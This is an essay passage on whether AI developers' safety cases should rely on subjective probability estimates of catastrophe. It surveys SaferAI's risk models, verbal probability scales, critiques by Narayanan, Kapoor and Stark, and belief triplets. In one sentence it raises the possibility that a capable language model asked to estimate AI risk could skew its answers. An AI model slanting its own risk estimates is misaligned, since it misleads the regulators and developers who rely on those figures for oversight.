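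Some of the most insistent demands for numbers come from people who think the risk is enormous. In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, Collman, Rogero and Brewer reviewed five AI companies' safety frameworks, dated between December 2023 and March 2025. The essay was part of a series from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has long warned about advanced AI, though the three speak only for themselves. They found that none of the frameworks provided for estimating probabilities. They want each company to estimate the total risk it is creating, the reliability of its safeguards and the chance that its tests miss a dangerous capability. They also want it to state how much risk it will accept and explain how it arrived at each figure. They would accept a guess at first, as long as the company updates it.

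Collman and colleagues' best example is AI that is extremely good at persuading people. Anthropic had left this danger out of its commitments on the grounds that nobody understood it well enough yet. They reply that a lack of understanding is no reason to leave it out, but that a well-supported claim that the risk is below some percentage would be a good one.

They anticipate the objection that people would only say the companies' numbers were wrong, and reply that inviting such criticism is largely the purpose of asking for numbers. They expect the figures to look poorly justified once others can examine them, so a regulator who accepts a developer's estimate does not necessarily help the developer. Companies have an incentive to report low figures, but they have much the same incentive when they choose between "low" and "very low". Anthropic's report of August 2026 still gives its ratings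 in words, so on this point the complaint still largely applies.

### What readers make of "unlikely"

In 1951 American intelligence analysts wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia that year was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, one of the senior officials responsible, later asked the colleagues who had agreed on this sentence what odds they had meant. As he recalled in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), their answers ranged from 20% to 80%, a disagreement they had not noticed when they agreed on the wording.

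Official definitions of probability phrases only partly prevent misunderstanding. Budescu, Por and colleagues (2014), in *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*, tested how people in 24 countries read the phrases that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change defines numerically. Readers took the phrases to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the panel intended. They interpreted them more accurately when the numerical range appeared next to the phrase. Institutions also define the same words differently. A 15% chance is "very unlikely" on the scale that American intelligence agencies use, but only "unlikely" on the climate panel's.

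Subjective forecasts can lose accuracy when different probabilities, such as 12% and 18%, are both reported as "very unlikely". *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) tested this using 888,328 forecasts from a tournament on world politics. Rounding the numerical forecasts to match common verbal categories, including the ones recommended to intelligence analysts, consistently made them less accurate. The best forecasters lost the most accuracy, presumably because their finer distinctions contained more information.

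The tournament asked about events that could be checked soon afterwards, and its results don't show whether anyone can distinguish a 0.1% risk from a 0.01% risk. But scores of this kind also understate the harm rounding would do to an AI safety case. Under the Brier score, a standard measure of forecasting accuracy, a forecaster who says $q$ when the true probability is $p$ does worse, on average, by $(q-p)^2$ than one who says $p$. Saying 5% when the truth is 0.1% adds only about 0.002 to the penalty, on a scale from 0 to 1, even though it overstates the risk fiftyfold. The lowest category on the American intelligence scale runs from 1% to 5%, so the scale has no category for the developer's 0.1% or for the limit of one in ten million that Buhl and colleagues used.

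Numerical estimates are also easier to prove wrong than verbal ones. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) points out that a prediction that AI will "significantly" increase damage is very hard to falsify. If modelers predict a tenfold increase and the damage reported the next year hasn't changed, they know they need to re-examine their assumptions.

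### SaferAI's method

A developer still needs a way to come up with the number. In December 2025, Murray and his co-authors at SaferAI, a non-profit, published one of the most detailed procedures so far. It is meant to support claims such as "there is an X% probability of more than Y dollars of cyber damage a year". It has six steps, which SaferAI has tried out most fully on cyberattacks.

The first step is to choose scenarios. An analyst combines types of attacker, target and method of attack, then narrows the list using historical data, plausibility and the ways AI might help. In the cyber example, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) narrows 560 possible combinations to nine scenarios, ranging from fraudulent emails sent by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states.

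In the second step, the analyst breaks each scenario into parameters that somebody could plausibly estimate. For cyberattacks, expected annual damage is

$$R=N\times A\times\Big(\prod_i p_i\Big)\times D,$$

where $N$ is the number of attackers, $A$ is the number of attempts each makes in a year and $D$ is the damage from one successful attack. Each $p_i$ is the chance that the attackers complete one stage of the attack, such as getting into the network, given that they completed the stage before.

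The third step is to estimate all of these for a world with little or no AI. Here the analyst can use real base rates, incident reports and case studies, and an expert reviews the result. To test whether such reviewers pay attention, SaferAI secretly falsified three of the twelve probabilities it sent to one of them. He objected to all three, which is reassuring, though the test involved only one reviewer.

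The fourth step is to choose measurements of AI capability to tie the estimates to. SaferAI used two benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks. Cybench consists of hacking competition problems, and BountyBench covers finding and exploiting weaknesses in realistic software.

The fifth step uses subjective probabilities. Experts answer questions such as "If this is the hardest task the AI can solve, what is the chance that a criminal group using it could develop this malware?" For each parameter and each level of capability, they give the lowest and highest plausible values, a best guess, and their confidence that the true value lies within that range. They then discuss their answers and answer again. One ransomware scenario, in which criminals lock up a small company's data and demand payment, needed 50 sets of estimates from each expert. SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts for it,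 and nine agreed.

Because this is so laborious, SaferAI used people for that one scenario only. For the other eight, it had the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 simulate five cybersecurity experts, and a human expert checked the results for implausible values.

The last step is a simulation in which a computer picks one expert at random, draws a value for every parameter from the range that expert gave, and multiplies the values together. After many repetitions, the results form a distribution of possible annual damage, which shows how much the experts' uncertainty and disagreement widen the range of estimates.

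Some invented figures show how AI's contributions add up, or rather multiply.

| Parameter | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 100 | 120 |
| Attempts per group per year | 20 | 25 |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 10% | 15% |
| Damage per success | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Expected annual damage | $100 million | $225 million |

The expected damage more than doubles, even though no single parameter rises by more than 50%. An evaluator who looked only at whether the AI made each attack more likely to succeed would miss much of the increase.

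### What the cyber models found

In seven of the nine scenarios, SaferAI's estimates imply that the AI of October 2025 increased expected damage. The estimated increase was largest for fraudulent emails sent by amateurs. Estimated damage rose further when SaferAI assumed an AI that could solve all the tasks in both benchmarks. None of the four main factors explained most of the increase across the scenarios.

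In the other two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies, AI appeared to *reduce* the damage. Murray and colleagues suspect this is partly an artefact. The simulated experts' responses suggested that current AI tools might hinder a skilled attacker, which is possible, but their ranges were also narrower and more symmetrical than the baseline's. If most attacks cost a million dollars and a few cost a hundred million, the few account for much of the average, so an estimate that leaves them out will show a fall in risk that has nothing to do with AI.

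In the ransomware scenario, the language model's probability estimates were within 6% of the human experts' on average and never more than 15% away. Its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. Because the estimates are multiplied together, the increase in total risk calculated from the human experts' estimates could be more than ten times as large as the one calculated from the model's.

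A gap of that size is a good reason not to approve or refuse anything based on these figures, and Murray and colleagues say that nobody should use the exact numbers for decisions yet. The gap also illustrates what they see as the benefit of publishing numbers, that experts can pinpoint where they disagree. Here the two sets of estimators roughly agree about how often an attack would work but disagree about how many attacks there would be and how much they would cost. Nobody would have known where they disagreed if both had reported only that AI "meaningfully increases" the risk from ransomware.

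The method also produces testable predictions. Murray and colleagues expect that once AI systems can solve all of BountyBench, each ransomware group will carry out many more attacks that both steal and encrypt the victim's data, enough for security companies to notice.

The main weakness for this report's question is that SaferAI picked a field with base rates. Criminals attack companies every day, so experts have a baseline to adjust. Murray and colleagues give the example of unskilled hackers attacking the control systems of a uranium plant, which they assume does not happen at present. The baseline number of attackers is therefore zero, and multiplying zero still gives zero. Experts would have to estimate the absolute number of attackers without a baseline, which Murray and colleagues acknowledge is a different sort of problem. The developer's 0.1% chance of an attack that kills 1,000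 people is much more like the uranium plant example than like ransomware. SaferAI thinks its method can be extended to biological weapons and loss of control, but has tested it in depth only on cyberattacks.

The models also leave out how defenders would respond, which could make the estimates too high, and they assume that attackers can get around the AI developer's safeguards. The experts estimated average damage without modelling rare, enormous disasters separately, and SaferAI thinks this probably makes the estimates too low. That omission is the most serious one for a regulator worried about catastrophes.

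*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), also from SaferAI, argues that safety cases cannot replace such risk models, because a safety case is not meant to map every route from a danger to harm or estimate how likely each one is. The paper instead recommends that developers include the models in their safety cases, where they could serve as evidence that the developer has identified and estimated the main hazards.

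### Networks and bands

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) compares SaferAI's method with a Bayesian network that several of the same researchers had proposed earlier that year. A Bayesian network is a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects, and each effect has a probability for every combination of its causes. SaferAI also uses Bayesian networks, but each one follows a single kind of attack from start to finish. The alternative network is meant to represent the whole situation, including defences, and to show whether the risk has crossed a threshold at which a regulator should act, for example by pausing deployment or ordering an audit. When a new test result or incident comes in, the analyst updates the probabilities that depend on it.

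A Bayesian network fits a regulator's question more closely, but it needs many probabilities, most of which experts would have to supply. An effect with three yes-or-no causes needs eight, and one with ten needs 1,024. A standard network also can't represent feedback, such as attackers changing their tactics after defenders improve theirs.

Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, ask for less precision. Probabilistic risk assessment is the nuclear industry's technique of tracing how individual failures could combine into an accident and estimating the probability of each. In their version for AI, the assessor works systematically through a system's capabilities, knowledge and access to tools, looking for ways each could lead to harm, and then places the likelihood and severity in broad bands that can span orders of magnitude. Murray and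 colleagues quote their formula for likelihood:

$$P(\text{harm})=P(\text{capability exists})\times P(\text{misuse}\mid\text{exists})\times P(\text{harm}\mid\text{misuse}).$$

If an assessor puts these three probabilities at 50%, 2% and 10%, their product is 0.1%, and the assessor would report a band around that figure and the assumptions behind it. A band seems to fit what anybody knows about such risks better than a single figure does. Bands work well when the regulator's limit is far outside them. An estimate of "between one in 10,000 and one in 100" is of little help if the limit is one in 1,000.

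### What 22 experts left open

Jackson and her co-authors based much of their paper on a workshop with 22 experts in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance. They are surprisingly candid about how much remains unsettled, given that they include people behind all three proposals.

The participants disagreed about how detailed a model should be. More detail allows more realism, but each added parameter may be correlated with all the others. Five parameters form ten pairs that might be correlated, and ten parameters form 45. Most current models treat the parameters as independent, although an AI that is good at writing malware is probably also good at hiding it. Several participants doubted that the available data could justify complicated models at all, and worried that the detail would create a false sense of accuracy.

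There was also no good way to validate the results. An insurer can compare a flood model with records of past floods, but the catastrophes these models describe have not happened, and the models are meant to help prevent them. Jackson and colleagues suggest checking whether the conclusions hold when the inputs change, and testing parts of a model by experiment, for instance by measuring how much better novice hackers do with AI than without it. A model could pass both checks and still be wrong about the total risk.

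They also didn't settle who should provide the estimates. Few people understand both biological weapons and AI, for example, and it isn't clear whether skilled general forecasters can replace them on technical questions. Language models are cheap and available, but using them to estimate the danger from language models is circular, and a sufficiently capable one might have incentives to skew its answers.

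The workshop concluded that many of these risk models may in effect give only a lower bound on the risk, because no set of scenarios covers everything that could go wrong. This matters a lot for regulators because a lower bound above the limit can show that an AI model is too dangerous to release, but no lower bound can show that it is safe enough. A developer's safety case has to show that the model is safe enough, which is harder for these methods to support.

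The participants were more optimistic about comparisons. They leaned towards building several models with different assumptions, as climate scientists do, and checking where the results agree. Two models might give very different estimates of the annual damage but still both show that one safeguard reduces it more than another. A regulator could act on that ranking without accepting either damage estimate.

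### Letting the estimate inform the decision

In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) argue that subjective estimates should inform, but not determine, the decision to release a model. A risk threshold limits how likely a given harm may be, while a capability threshold limits what a model may be able to do before its developer has to add safeguards. They think risk thresholds are better in principle, because the public cares about harm rather than test scores. A company that commits to a limit in advance will also find it harder to decide afterwards that the risk it has found is acceptable. And measuring risks in a common unit, such as expected deaths, would show whether the company is being strict about biological weapons and lax about cyberattacks.

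A risk threshold is only as good as the estimates compared with it, and Koessler and colleagues consider those highly unreliable for frontier AI. Capabilities are much easier to test, so the researchers propose that a company first choose a risk threshold, then use a risk model to work out roughly which capabilities would push the risk above it, and set its capability thresholds accordingly. The company would then mainly check new models against the capability thresholds. Even when setting those thresholds, it should treat the risk estimate as one consideration among several, alongside expert judgement and ordinary principles of safe design, such as having more than one safeguard.

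Once a company has turned its subjective probability estimate into a capability threshold, outsiders see only the threshold, so a bad estimate can go unnoticed for years. The company could mostly avoid this problem by publishing the estimate with the threshold.

Koessler and colleagues would also allow a more direct use of risk estimates. Suppose the regulator's limit for an attack that kills 1,000 people is 0.01% a year and the developer reports 0.1%. Under a strict rule, the regulator would have to refuse approval. Under their proposal, the developer could instead have to notify its board or the regulator, either of which might have a veto, or pay for deeper testing by outsiders. A developer that reported 0.005% would not get automatic approval either, because its model might still have crossed a capability threshold. Koessler and colleagues would give the estimates more weight as the methods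 improve, though they do not say how reliable an estimate would have to be before it could be the sole basis for a decision.

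## The case for refusing subjective estimates

Koessler and colleagues would let an unreliable estimate inform a decision but not determine it. Some critics think even this gives the estimate too much weight. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor imagine announcing an 80% chance that aliens will land on Earth within ten years. Nobody would act on that forecast without asking for evidence, and Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to treat estimates of AI catastrophe the same way.

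### Where a forecast gets its authority

Most risk estimates rest on past cases. A car insurer's estimate might shift by about 20% with the choice of reference class, which is still accurate enough for setting premiums. Other estimates rest on a theory people have reason to trust. Asteroid impacts are a rare example of a threat to humanity whose risk can be estimated both ways. Astronomers have recorded thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate from them to large ones nobody has seen. Physicists can work out, partly from nuclear weapons tests, how large an impact would have to be to raise enough dust to ruin harvests worldwide.

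Narayanan and Kapoor argue that forecasters of an AI catastrophe have neither a useful reference class nor a tested theory. People have proposed animal extinctions and the industrial revolution as reference classes, but neither helps to estimate whether anyone will build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it. Forecasters therefore have only their own judgement, and Narayanan and Kapoor call the resulting estimates "feelings dressed up as numbers". In a 2022 tournament, AI experts and skilled general forecasters spent months trying to persuade one another. The median expert put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median forecaster put it at 0.38%. Narayanan and Kapoor read the participants' reasons and found mostly the kind of speculation anyone might offer.

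Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is political as well as statistical. Someone who predicts the winner of a horse race owes nobody an explanation, but a government that restricts the open release of AI models burdens people who would have used them, and it owes them a reason they can examine. Narayanan and Kapoor don't mind if companies use subjective forecasts privately, and they agree that a one-off event can have a probability. They also think forecasters should keep publishing, with a clear account of their method and evidence, so that policymakers can judge whether the justification is good enough. They made the argument again, just as strongly, in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025).

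The essay ends awkwardly, with the claim that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk. One reader asked in the comments how anyone could know this if forecasts are so unreliable, and why policies should have to work if the risk is negligible but not if it is high. Other critics asked how much restrictions would increase the risk. These objections are fair but not decisive, because judging that a policy would raise a risk takes less evidence than estimating the risk's probability. For example, people can reasonably believe that a lock deters burglars without knowing how often burglars would otherwise come.

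A bigger difficulty is that when a regulator applies the essay to safety cases, the effect of refusing subjective estimates depends on who carries the burden of proof. Narayanan and Kapoor deliberately ignore the possibility that estimates are too low, arguing that people who use high estimates to justify restrictions carry that burden. But a developer uses a low estimate to get permission. If the law lets companies release models unless the state can show a danger, refusing subjective estimates makes release easier. Release becomes harder if a model counts as unsafe until its developer shows otherwise, as Buhl and colleagues propose, because the refusal takes away one of the developer's arguments. Narayanan and Kapoor would presumably dislike the second kind of law, but their argument about unsupported numbers applies under both.

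This argument is somewhat weaker against the developer's 0.1% estimate than against estimates of human extinction, because non-state groups have killed more than 1,000 people in an attack before, and the developer's estimate covers one model for one year.

### Track records on rare events

Narayanan and Kapoor think a forecaster's good record on other questions can't justify an unexplained estimate of a rare event's probability. In their thought experiment, forecaster F knows the true probability of every event and reports it. Forecaster G knows it too but never reports less than 1%. If the true probabilities range evenly from 0 to 1, their forecasts differ on only one question in a hundred. Each would have to make about a hundred million forecasts before F had a 95% chance of the better logarithmic score, a common measure of accuracy. With the Brier score, it would take about a trillion.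 Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that nobody can detect a forecaster who systematically exaggerates small risks.

That conclusion is too strong. The numbers are so large because F and G answer different questions, so luck swamps the small difference in skill. If both answer the same questions, most of the luck cancels out, and about 100,000 are enough under either score. An examiner who asked only about events with a true probability below 1% would need even fewer, roughly

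$$N\approx\frac{10}{\varepsilon},$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the lowest probability G will give. For 1% that is about a thousand questions. Some five of the events would happen, while G's forecasts would add up to ten.

Someone could conceivably assemble a thousand such questions. But testing whether a forecaster can reliably give probabilities below 0.1% takes about 10,000 questions on events rarer than that, and testing at Buhl and colleagues' limit of one in ten million takes a hundred million. At that level, Narayanan and Kapoor are right in practice.

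### Stark's "quantifauxcation"

Philip Stark, a statistician at Berkeley, raises a more basic objection in *Pay No Attention to the Model Behind the Curtain* (2022). He coins the word "quantifauxcation" for assigning a meaningless number to something and then concluding that the number must mean something because it is a number.

One of Stark's examples is the method that many countries use to write building codes for earthquake zones. If a region has had a magnitude 8 earthquake about once a century, the method assigns a 1% chance of another in any year. Stark replies that once a century is a rate, and that a rate becomes a probability only if chance produced it. Suppose one person in a group of 100 will die next year. Each of them might put their own risk at 1%. But one person in the group is also called Philip, and it would be silly for anyone there to wonder whether they have a 1% chance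 of being Philip. If a killer plans to shoot the tallest person, chance plays no more part in who dies than in who is called Philip. The 1% is a real probability if the group draws lots to decide who dies.

Engineers who use the earthquake method in effect assume that each year's earthquakes are random, like a card dealt from a well-shuffled deck. Stark finds no basis for this in the physics, and real earthquakes cluster in space and time. He adds that three recent destructive earthquakes struck places that hazard maps showed as relatively safe. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because destructive earthquakes will eventually strike some of the many places that even an accurate map rates as low-risk.

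He also suggests comparing earthquakes to terrorist bombings. People know that some targets are easier than others, but terrorists don't choose when to strike at random, and bombings are too rare for anyone to test a model of them properly. This comparison counts against the developer's 0.1%, which is an estimate of the probability of just such an attack.

Stark's deeper objection is that analysts often treat ignorance as if it were chance, representing what they don't know by a subjective probability and then combining it with measured frequencies in one calculation. To Stark, this is like claiming that putting something on a scale and thinking hard about it are equally good ways to find out how much it weighs. He is just as critical of computer simulations. On his view, the curve of possible damage that SaferAI's simulation produces can only show what follows from the experts' assumptions.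 Murray and his co-authors could accept this, since showing how the assumptions combine is part of their purpose, but readers who see the curve may forget this limitation.

A defender of subjective probability would answer that the 0.1% describes what somebody knows and doesn't imply that terrorists act at random. The statistician Philip Dawid makes a version of this point in *On Individual Risk* (2018), which shows how forecasters can sensibly give probabilities between 0 and 1 for a completely deterministic system if they lack the information that would settle the outcome. This seems right, and it means that ignorance alone doesn't make a probability meaningless. Stark's scale is still a good reason to trust the two sorts of number differently, and to make developers state which sort they are offering.

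How much the difference matters depends on how people use the number. In 1999 a US Geological Survey group with more than 100 members (USGS, *Calculating the Earthquake Odds*) gave a 70% chance, plus or minus 10 points, of an earthquake of magnitude 6.7 or more in the San Francisco Bay Area before 2030. Stark and the statistician David Freedman concluded in *What is the Chance of an Earthquake?* (2009) that no standard interpretation of probability fits that figure. The agency still publishes such figures. In *Earthquake outlook for the San Francisco Bay region 2014–2043*, Aagaard, Blair and colleagues (2016) report a 72% chance before 2043 and urge residents to prepare. That is a reasonable use of an unreliable number, because bolting a bookcase to the wall would make sense even at 40%. But a regulator with a limit of 0.5% could make the wrong decision by relying on a developer's estimate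 of 0.1% that could as easily be 1%.

The arguments so far might only justify giving the number little weight. Stark's remarks on anchoring, people's tendency to stay close to the first figure they hear, come closer to justifying its exclusion. He recalls the physicist Robert Millikan, whose measurement of the electron's charge was slightly too low. Later measurements took about 60 years to reach the right value, perhaps because physicists distrusted any result far from Millikan's. If people with laboratory instruments find it that hard to disregard an earlier number, an official who has read "0.1%" on the first page of a safety case will probably find it harder. Instead of excluding the number, a regulator could have its staff write down their own estimate before they read the developer's.

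### Whether the reference class problem is special to AI

One response to Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that AI catastrophe has no reference class is that no event has a single correct one. Dawid imagines a student, Karl, who is about to sit a statistics exam. Suppose Karl fails 10% of his exams, while 40% of students fail statistics. Both figures are frequencies from real records, and both are sensible estimates of how likely Karl is to fail. Karl's own repeat attempts at statistics would give a third estimate, if there were enough of them. Narrowing the reference class by adding detail helps only up to a point. An insurer estimating whether a man called Sam will die within a year can match him on age, sex, smoking and exercise, but each new detail shrinks the group, until Sam is the only person in it.

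The philosopher Alan Hájek argued in *The Reference Class Problem Is Your Problem Too* (2007) that the reference class problem also affects people who don't define probability as frequency. Those who define it as degree of belief can avoid the problem by allowing any coherent belief, but then it is unclear why anybody should be guided by the result. If they add a rule connecting beliefs to evidence, such as "believe in line with what happened in similar cases", they have to decide which cases are similar. Hájek proposes treating every probability as conditional, so that Karl has one probability of failing given his own record and another given everyone's record in statistics. He concedes that this doesn't settle which probability to act on.

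If the problem also affects life insurance, it can't by itself justify rejecting estimates about AI while accepting an insurer's. Narayanan and Kapoor more or less grant this when they call the difference one of degree rather than kind. The difference is still large. An insurer can try several ways of grouping drivers and see which one best predicts next year's claims, and the reasonable groupings produce roughly similar estimates. For the developer's model, the estimates ranged from zero to about 8% a year depending on the class, and nobody will be able to check which class predicts best.

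Dawid reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. He thinks that objective individual risks do not exist, so it makes no sense to ask whether a forecaster has found the true one. In his view, a forecaster who estimates the chance that a particular prisoner will commit a violent act after release can still earn "some limited confidence", provided there is enough relevant data and earlier forecasts have matched what happened across many prisoners. Parole boards see thousands of prisoners, while regulators of frontier AI have no comparable set of catastrophes. The reference class problem is therefore a poor argument against subjective probabilities in general, but the lack of data for testing any choice of class is a serious argument against using them in frontier AI safety cases.

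### The applicant supplies the number

A regulator might trust a disinterested expert's guess but has more reason to doubt a developer's, because the developer wants approval. Koessler and colleagues, who favour risk thresholds, list among the main objections to them that a company can steer an uncertain, subjective estimate towards the result it wants and make it look plausible. It can do this without lying. If five probabilities are multiplied together and the company lowers each one by a third, a change that would be hard to criticize in any one of them, the product falls by a factor of more than seven.

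Events will rarely expose a developer that understates its risk. Suppose the true risk of an attack is 5% a year and the developer says 0.1%. There is a 60% chance that ten years pass without an attack, and each year without one makes the developer's figure look more accurate than 5% would. Narayanan and Kapoor worry that forecasting contests encourage overestimates, because under the logarithmic score the penalty is unlimited for giving zero probability to an event that happens. A developer waiting for approval has a strong incentive to underestimate instead.

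Evidence of such behaviour is easiest to find where forecasts can be compared with outcomes. In *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects* (2002), Bent Flyvbjerg and two colleagues compared the forecast and actual costs of 258 transport projects. Nine out of ten cost more than forecast, the average overrun across all the projects was 28%, and forecasts had not improved in 70 years. Honest mistakes should have gone in both directions and shrunk with experience, so the researchers concluded that promoters had misrepresented costs to get their projects approved. AI developers have published too few probabilities of catastrophe for anyone to run a similar check.

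NASA management's estimate of a one in 100,000 risk for the space shuttle is a closer parallel, because it concerns a disaster. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* (1986), Feynman pointed out that at that risk NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one. Management did have data to draw on. Feynman cites nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, of which 121 failed, or about one in 25. Allowing for early mistakes and for special care with parts and inspections, he thought a risk slightly below one in 100 seemed achievable, but one in 1,000 probably did not. NASA officials objected that those rockets had carried no crew, and said that because the shuttle did, its probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman wondered whether they meant that it was close to 1 or that it ought to be.

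He suggested two explanations. Management may have wanted to reassure the government and protect its funding, or it may have sincerely believed the figure because it hardly communicated with its engineers. He didn't choose between them, so the shuttle case doesn't clearly show that management deliberately understated the risk. The distinction matters less for a regulator than it would for a court, since the number is wrong either way.

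The shuttle's history also counts against doing without numbers. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Although Safer, Space Shuttle Is Still a Risky Ride* (1996), NASA assured the public at the time of the first launch in 1981 that the shuttle was as safe as a Boeing 747. That claim included no probability, but it was at least as misleading as the estimate of one in 100,000. NASA had abandoned quantitative risk analysis later in the Apollo programme, partly because the calculated failure rates seemed too pessimistic, and it designed the shuttle using engineering judgement and documented procedures instead. Ten years after *Challenger*, GAO, the auditing office of the US Congress, was still reviewing NASA's efforts to adopt quantitative methods.

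collectSPACE reported that when NASA looked back with three decades of data, it found the shuttle had become about ten times safer since its first flight. NASA's late estimates put the risk of losing a shuttle at around one in 85 per mission, which would make the first flight's risk roughly one in nine. Even the engineers' estimate of one in 100 was therefore probably too optimistic for the early flights. The programme's manager said there had been "no way to know at the time". That supports Stark, but anyone who refused to use numbers in 1981 would have had only the comparison to an airliner.

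The incentive argument is about who makes the estimate. Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators check companies' estimates, require outside assessors, or make their own estimates. A company could also split the question among assessors, for example by having one judge how likely an attacker is to acquire a pathogen and another how likely the attacker is to produce it in quantity. An assessor who estimates only one stage can't easily aim for a particular total, although whoever picks the assessors still can. None of this would satisfy Stark, because an honest outsider may have no better basis for a number than the company has.

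### What a regulator could use instead

A regulator who rejects the 0.1% estimate still has to decide on the application. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that help across a range of possible risks, and their 2025 essay emphasizes resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand attacks and accidents whatever their source. They would also allow forecasts of more ordinary things, such as when AI will reach a certain level of performance on realistic tasks, because forecasters can build a track record on those. This is sensible advice for a government, but a regulator can't use it to determine whether a particular model may go on sale.

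Stark thinks people are better at ranking risks than at measuring them. He would ask how best to spend $10 million on strengthening a building, rather than how to give it a 90% chance of lasting a century. A regulator could similarly ask a developer what it would fix first with another $10 million for safeguards, and why it hasn't done so already. The regulator might learn more about the model's weak points from the answer than from a risk estimate of "0.1%", but would not learn when the developer has spent enough.

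Other industries have rules for deciding how far to reduce a risk, some of which Koessler and colleagues list. One is to reduce the risk until further measures would cost grossly more than they are worth. This avoids a fixed limit on risk, but the regulator can't judge what a safeguard is worth without some idea of how much risk it removes. Another is to require the best available technology. An inspector can apply that rule without estimating a probability, by comparing the developer's safeguards with the best that anyone has shown to work. But the best available safeguards may not be good enough, and a frontier developer may be the first to need better ones.

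Capability thresholds partly fill that gap. The regulator could ban the sale of any model that can guide a novice through the hardest steps of making a biological weapon, unless its safeguards have withstood a specified series of attacks by outside experts. Inspectors can test for both conditions, and the developer gains nothing by estimating the risk at 0.1% instead of 1%. The developer would still gain by making the model look less capable in the tests, so the regulator would need to control how they are run. Setting the threshold would still require a subjective judgement of probability, but the regulator would make it before any application arrived and apply the same one to every company.

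## The case for numbers that show ignorance

A regulator who distrusts the developer's 0.1% estimate can still use numbers. Some critics of single probabilities think one figure shouldn't have to express both how likely an attack is and how little anyone knows about it, so they would ask the developer for a second or third number.

### Belief, probability and Plausibility

*Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) proposes using numbers that show ignorance when estimating the risk of AI catastrophes. Lohn, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), explains the idea with a six-sided die. Suppose someone has seen only three of its faces, one with a star and two blank. A third of the visible faces have a star, so 1/3 is a reasonable probability that the next roll will show one. But only one face in six definitely has a star, so the evidence supports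 a star only to a degree of 1/6, which Lohn calls Belief. Two faces definitely have no star, so at most four could have one, and Lohn calls this upper limit of 4/6 Plausibility. The gap between Belief and Plausibility is ignorance about the three unseen faces, and turning the die over would remove it.

For a catastrophe, Lohn would ask experts how certain they are that it will happen ($C$), how certain they are that it won't ($N$), and how much they don't know ($I$). The three numbers add up to 1, and he writes them as a triplet, [C, N, I]. The die's triplet is [1/6, 2/6, 3/6]. Belief is $C$, Plausibility is $C+I$, and the probability is

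$$p=\frac{C}{C+N}.$$

The triplets [0.25, 0.75, 0] and [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] both give a probability of 25%. An expert who offers the first knows everything relevant and thinks catastrophe is a matter of chance, with a probability of one in four. More research would be pointless, and a regulator should presumably refuse approval. An expert who offers the second has almost no evidence either way, with a Belief of 0.1% and a Plausibility of 99.7%. In that case, the regulator would do better to find out more before making a permanent decision.

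Triplets might also show what people disagree about. In one study, a group of skeptics put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 0.1%, and a group of concerned experts put it at 25%. Lohn points out that both groups could have the same Belief, though nobody asked them for triplets. The triplets [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] and [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998] yield 0.1% and 25% respectively, and they differ only in the evidence against catastrophe and the amount of ignorance.

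The developer's 0.1% could conceal similar differences.

| Triplet | Belief | Probability | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| [0.001, 0.999, 0] | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| [0.00001, 0.00999, 0.99] | 0.001% | 0.1% | 99% |
| [0.001, 0, 0.999] | 0.1% | 100% | 100% |

The first triplet describes a developer who has studied the danger exhaustively, the second describes one who has hardly looked, and the third describes one who has a trace of evidence for an attack and none against it. Lohn's formula handles this third case badly. It turns the trace of evidence into certainty because it assumes that the missing information would resemble the information at hand. Another common conversion splits the ignorance equally between the two outcomes, which turns the second triplet into a probability of about 50%. It seems safer to ask for the triplet and not convert it.

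The ignorance figure is itself a guess. Nobody can count the possible outcomes of the AI problem the way they can count the unseen faces of a die, so Stark's objection to invented numbers applies to "0.99" too. Lohn concedes that Belief and Plausibility are still attempts to quantify the unknowable, and that analysts have had less practice with them than with probabilities. He mainly wants to communicate risk better, not to measure it more accurately.

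### When worse data looks safer

Ignorance can also lower a probability, as satellite trackers have found. Suppose two satellites will collide if they pass within 20 metres of each other, and the tracking data point to a direct hit. If the typical error in each direction is 20 metres, the standard calculation gives a 39% chance of collision. If the error is 200 metres, the chance falls to 0.5%, because the calculation spreads the same probability over a much larger area. *False confidence, non-additive beliefs, and valid statistical inference* (2016) discusses this effect, known as probability dilution, and warns that an analyst who takes the low figure at face value may conclude that a satellite is safe when it isn't.

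A Bayesian could reply that 0.5% is a fair estimate for someone with such poor data, since most objects in orbit miss each other. But a regulator who approves anything below 1% would then reward operators for bad tracking. A triplet avoids this, because a low Belief in a collision does not have to mean a high Belief in safety. An AI developer that has run few tests could similarly divide its probability among many possible outcomes, only one of them the attack, and arrive at 0.1% for the attack.

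### What happens when two experts disagree

A regulator will usually have more than one expert, and combining their triplets is harder than writing them down. The original method, Dempster's rule, multiplies each part of one triplet by each part of the other. If one expert's certainty of catastrophe is multiplied by the other's ignorance, the product counts towards catastrophe, because ignorance doesn't contradict it. If it is multiplied by the other's certainty of no catastrophe, the product counts as conflict.

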